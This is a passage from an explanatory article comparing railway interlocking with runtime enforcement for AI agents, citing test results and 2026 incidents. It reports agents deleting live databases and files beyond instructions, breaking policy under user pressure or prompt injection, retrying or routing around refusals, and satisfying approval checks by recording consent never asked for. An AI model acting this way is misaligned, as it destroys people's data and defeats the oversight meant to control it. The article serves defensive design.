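| System and model | Tasks | Runs that broke the rules, without and with enforcement | Tasks completed, without and with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | shop | 7.0%, 0% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
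| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 30.0%, 0% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
| Agent-C, GPT-5 | airline | 28.7%, 0% | 38.0%, 42.8% |
| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B | shop | 62.3%, 0% | 25.5%, 53.3% |
| LeanGuard, five Qwen models | shop, airline, telephone | at least 2%, 0% | 72.7%, 70.9% |

Agent-C's completion figures count a task only if the agent also kept the rules. An unguarded agent that did the job but broke a rule gets no credit, so part of the improvement comes from the scoring. LeanGuard's figures count completion separately from rule-keeping, and completion fell by 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance. When LeanGuard refused calls without giving a reason, completion fell by 3.8 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Agent-C also made tasks slower, with an average task on Qwen3-32B taking 480 seconds instead of 333.

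LeanGuard's result of zero violations covers only the formalised rules. When Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge each run against the full written policy, it found a violation in 9.7 per cent of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5 per cent with it. Some of the remaining cases were the judge's mistakes, and others were violations of requirements that the Lean rules did not include.

Enforcement made a larger difference when a user tried to make the agent misbehave. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden action in 29 per cent of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

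LeanGuard was also tested against attackers' instructions, with agents that were allowed to read but not write. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because many of them needed a write. Only the telephone company's tasks give a fair comparison, since they rarely needed writes. The success rate of attacks there fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent, and task completion hardly changed.

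The general pattern holds in other tests too. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports that, without enforcement, agents broke enforceable requirements in 20 to 78 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. It reports no drop in completed tasks when the requirements were enforced.

### Two lost databases

Two incidents from 2026 show what information an interlock would have needed. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and all the backups stored with it in a single API call. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

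An interlock could have refused this call whatever the agent intended. The storage service that will not delete a bucket with files in it already applies a suitable rule. A stronger rule would allow a deletion only if there is a backup that the deletion would not remove. The agent might then have deleted the backups before the database, so the rule would have to cover backups as well.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that the hosting company, Railway, recovered the data and extended its policy of 48-hour deletion delays. Under this policy, the system accepts the command but postpones the irreversible step, which helps only if somebody notices the mistake within 48 hours.

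The other incident involved a false input. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a Reddit account by a developer who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a comparison command in Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. The command needs a scratch database, which Prisma empties before replaying old migrations in it, but the agent gave it the address of the live database instead.

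Prisma reset all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared because the old migration files did not include them. The developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources.

"Empty only a scratch database" is a sound rule, but an interlock enforcing it would still have accepted this command if it relied on the agent to identify the scratch database. Similarly, the interlocking at Balasore received false information about the points. The interlock would have refused the command if the live database had carried its own identifying mark and the tool had read that mark before emptying anything. The previous section's rule that a migration needs a fresh backup might not have applied, because the agent had asked for a comparison.

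Both accounts come from people who had given the agent its access, and neither is an independent investigation. In both, a single call did the damage. A rule based on the state of the database at that moment would have been enough to prevent it, and the order of the agent's earlier calls mattered only where it affected that state.

### Writing the conflict table for changing software

A railway layout can stay the same for years, and engineers check the data again whenever it changes. Software changes far more often, and a new tool has no row in the conflict table. LeanGuard refuses any action that no rule permits, which is safe but stops the new tool from working until somebody writes rules for it.

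A missing case is more dangerous when the default is to proceed. In TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told a coding agent to work on copies of a project and leave the originals alone. An old copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location, here the live files. The agent wrote a script to clear out that copy. According to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, the script protected junctions at the top level but not those inside other folders. The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 live ones.

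A warning would have been useless at about 540 files a second. The agent had written its own protective rule and overlooked a case, as human designers also do. Making the live files read-only for the agent's account would have protected them even if nobody had thought of junctions.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tried to speed up the writing of rules by having a language model draft them from a written policy. Ordinary code then checked each draft against the tool descriptions, and repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the 79 drafts for an airline and 13 per cent of the 53 for a shop. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look up customers to authenticate them, so no conversation could have proceeded. Another required the customer's confirmation before eight tools that only read data. A larger model made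 the same kinds of errors, so the check would still be needed with a better model.

Some rules are well formed but still refuse legitimate work. To find these, Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent without enforcement had completed its task correctly. One rule would have refused 95.9 per cent of the calls it governed in those conversations. The replay resembles testing an interlocking from the track plan by setting up every route that trains need.

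The finished rules reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the airline's policy from 66.3 per cent (234 of 353) to 2.6 per cent (3 of 116). For the shop, the share fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. Task completion did not fall, although the airline agent made only a third as many changes. The 66.3 per cent figure uses a strict reading of when a customer has confirmed something; a looser reading gives 36.8 per cent. Yu and colleagues work for the company that built the system, but they also published their counts of defective drafts.

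These checks find rules that cannot work and rules that block legitimate actions, but like a symmetry check on a railway's control table, they can't find a conflict that nobody wrote down.

An interlock also needs commands that it can recognise. A lever frame has a fixed number of levers, and its designer knows what each one moves. Some agents, however, operate a computer through its screen, where the same click can be harmless or destructive depending on what is open. *OSGuard* (2026) tested such an agent on tasks with added hazards, and 37.8 per cent of runs completed the task unsafely. The best guardrail judged 79.9 per cent of individual actions correctly in a separate test, but it reduced the unsafe completions only modestly.

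### Trying again, or trying another way

A refused agent may repeat the call. In the tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents that were refused without a reason made 983 blocked calls for 620 different actions. When the refusals gave reasons, agents made 719 blocked calls for 526 actions. They were also more likely to meet the missing requirement and then make the call, but did so for only 9.1 per cent of refused actions, compared with 5.5 per cent without reasons.

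Repeating a call does not weaken a check that depends on the system's state, just as a locked lever stays locked even if a signalman pulls it forty times. But repeated calls waste time, and the agent may look for another way to get the same result. *Agentao* (2026) describes a system that answers every denied call with an instruction not to attempt the action by other means, which works only if the model obeys. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) allow a limited number of retries, then block the call permanently and send the whole history to a person. This limits the wasted time, but the person must then decide whether the refusal was correct, which is the judgment the dispatcher at Bad Aibling got wrong.

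A railway has one set of controls for its points, but an agent may hold credentials that let it reach a resource without going through the guard. Sankar and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to cases where every consequential call passes through LeanGuard. The best solution is to enforce the rule in the resource itself, as with the database write permissions in the previous section.

### Preconditions met in name only

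Some rules require the customer's approval before an action. To record this approval, Kamath and colleagues gave their agents a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only adds a note to Agent-C's record that the customer has approved. A rule can then require this note before a refund. But the agent makes the note itself, so it could satisfy the rule by calling the tool without ever asking the customer.

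Railways addressed this problem with points detection, and LeanGuard does something similar. The program running the agent, not the language model, creates the record of approval and ties it to the exact action, its details and the current version of the data. An approval for one refund does not cover a different amount, and the agent cannot use it twice. In the tests, though, a second language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and its errors sometimes led to incorrect approval records. A real screen would avoid those errors, but the record would still not show whether the person who pressed the button had read the request.

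### Agents that wait for one another

A database transaction takes microseconds, while a language model takes seconds or minutes over each step. *Position* (2026) argues that this makes both of the usual ways of handling conflicts unsuitable for agents. With strict locking, an agent holds the resource while it works and the others wait. If five agents each need the same file for three minutes, the last one waits 12 minutes, so running them in parallel saves no time. The other way is to let them all work and check for conflicts at the end, as If-Match does, but then every agent but one may have to discard its three minutes of work.

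*CoAgent* (Lyu and Zhang, 2026) compared both methods on ten workloads in which agents competed for shared resources, and found that both methods lost nearly all the gain from working in parallel. The paper's own system notifies an agent when another has changed something it relied on. The agent then judges whether its plan still holds and repairs the affected steps. The results stayed within 5 per cent of the correctness of running the agents one after another, and the work went 1.4 times as fast.

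Like the bell in the first section, this is a warning, not a lock. A small loss of correctness may be worth the speed when agents edit program code, because somebody can undo a bad change, but not when a migration could damage every record. Reserving everything in one request, as the previous section proposed, prevents deadlock but does not shorten the queue.

*Atomix* (2026) takes a middle course by grouping an agent's calls into a transaction and controlling when their effects become permanent. It too works only if all calls pass through its adapters.

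Railways shortened the queue with sectional release, while keeping the interlocking just as strict. Agents could likewise reserve less at a time, such as one table instead of a whole database, and do their slow planning before reserving anything. But a train's route is known before it starts, whereas Lyu and Zhang point out that an agent's reads are broad and cannot be worked out in advance.
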